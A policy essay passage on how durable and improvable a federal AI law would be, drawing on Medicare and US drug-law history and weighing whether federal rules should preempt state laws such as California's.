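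Rules passed in a hurry may not last. Congress added catastrophic coverage to Medicare in 1988 and repealed it the next year, after older Americans protested the tax that paid for it. Colorado repealed its AI Act before it took effect. Laws are probably most vulnerable before they take effect, when companies can already estimate their costs and nobody has yet benefited. Once a federal statute is in force, the barriers that made it hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, so it is much more durable than an executive order.

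Legislators sometimes strengthen a weak law later, as they did with American drug law. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act banned mislabelled and adulterated drugs but did not require companies to prove that their products were safe. Congress added that requirement in 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. The early law was still useful, because the bureau that enforced it grew into the FDA, which later kept thalidomide off the American market.

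But this took 56 years, and both major improvements followed a disaster. A weak AI law would be more likely to improve if it created a regulator with technical staff and the power to write further rules, and required companies to report incidents to that regulator. Whether the law preempts state rules matters at least as much. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, California could keep strengthening its own rules while Congress argued. If a weak federal law overrode state laws, residents of California, New York and Illinois could have less protection than before.
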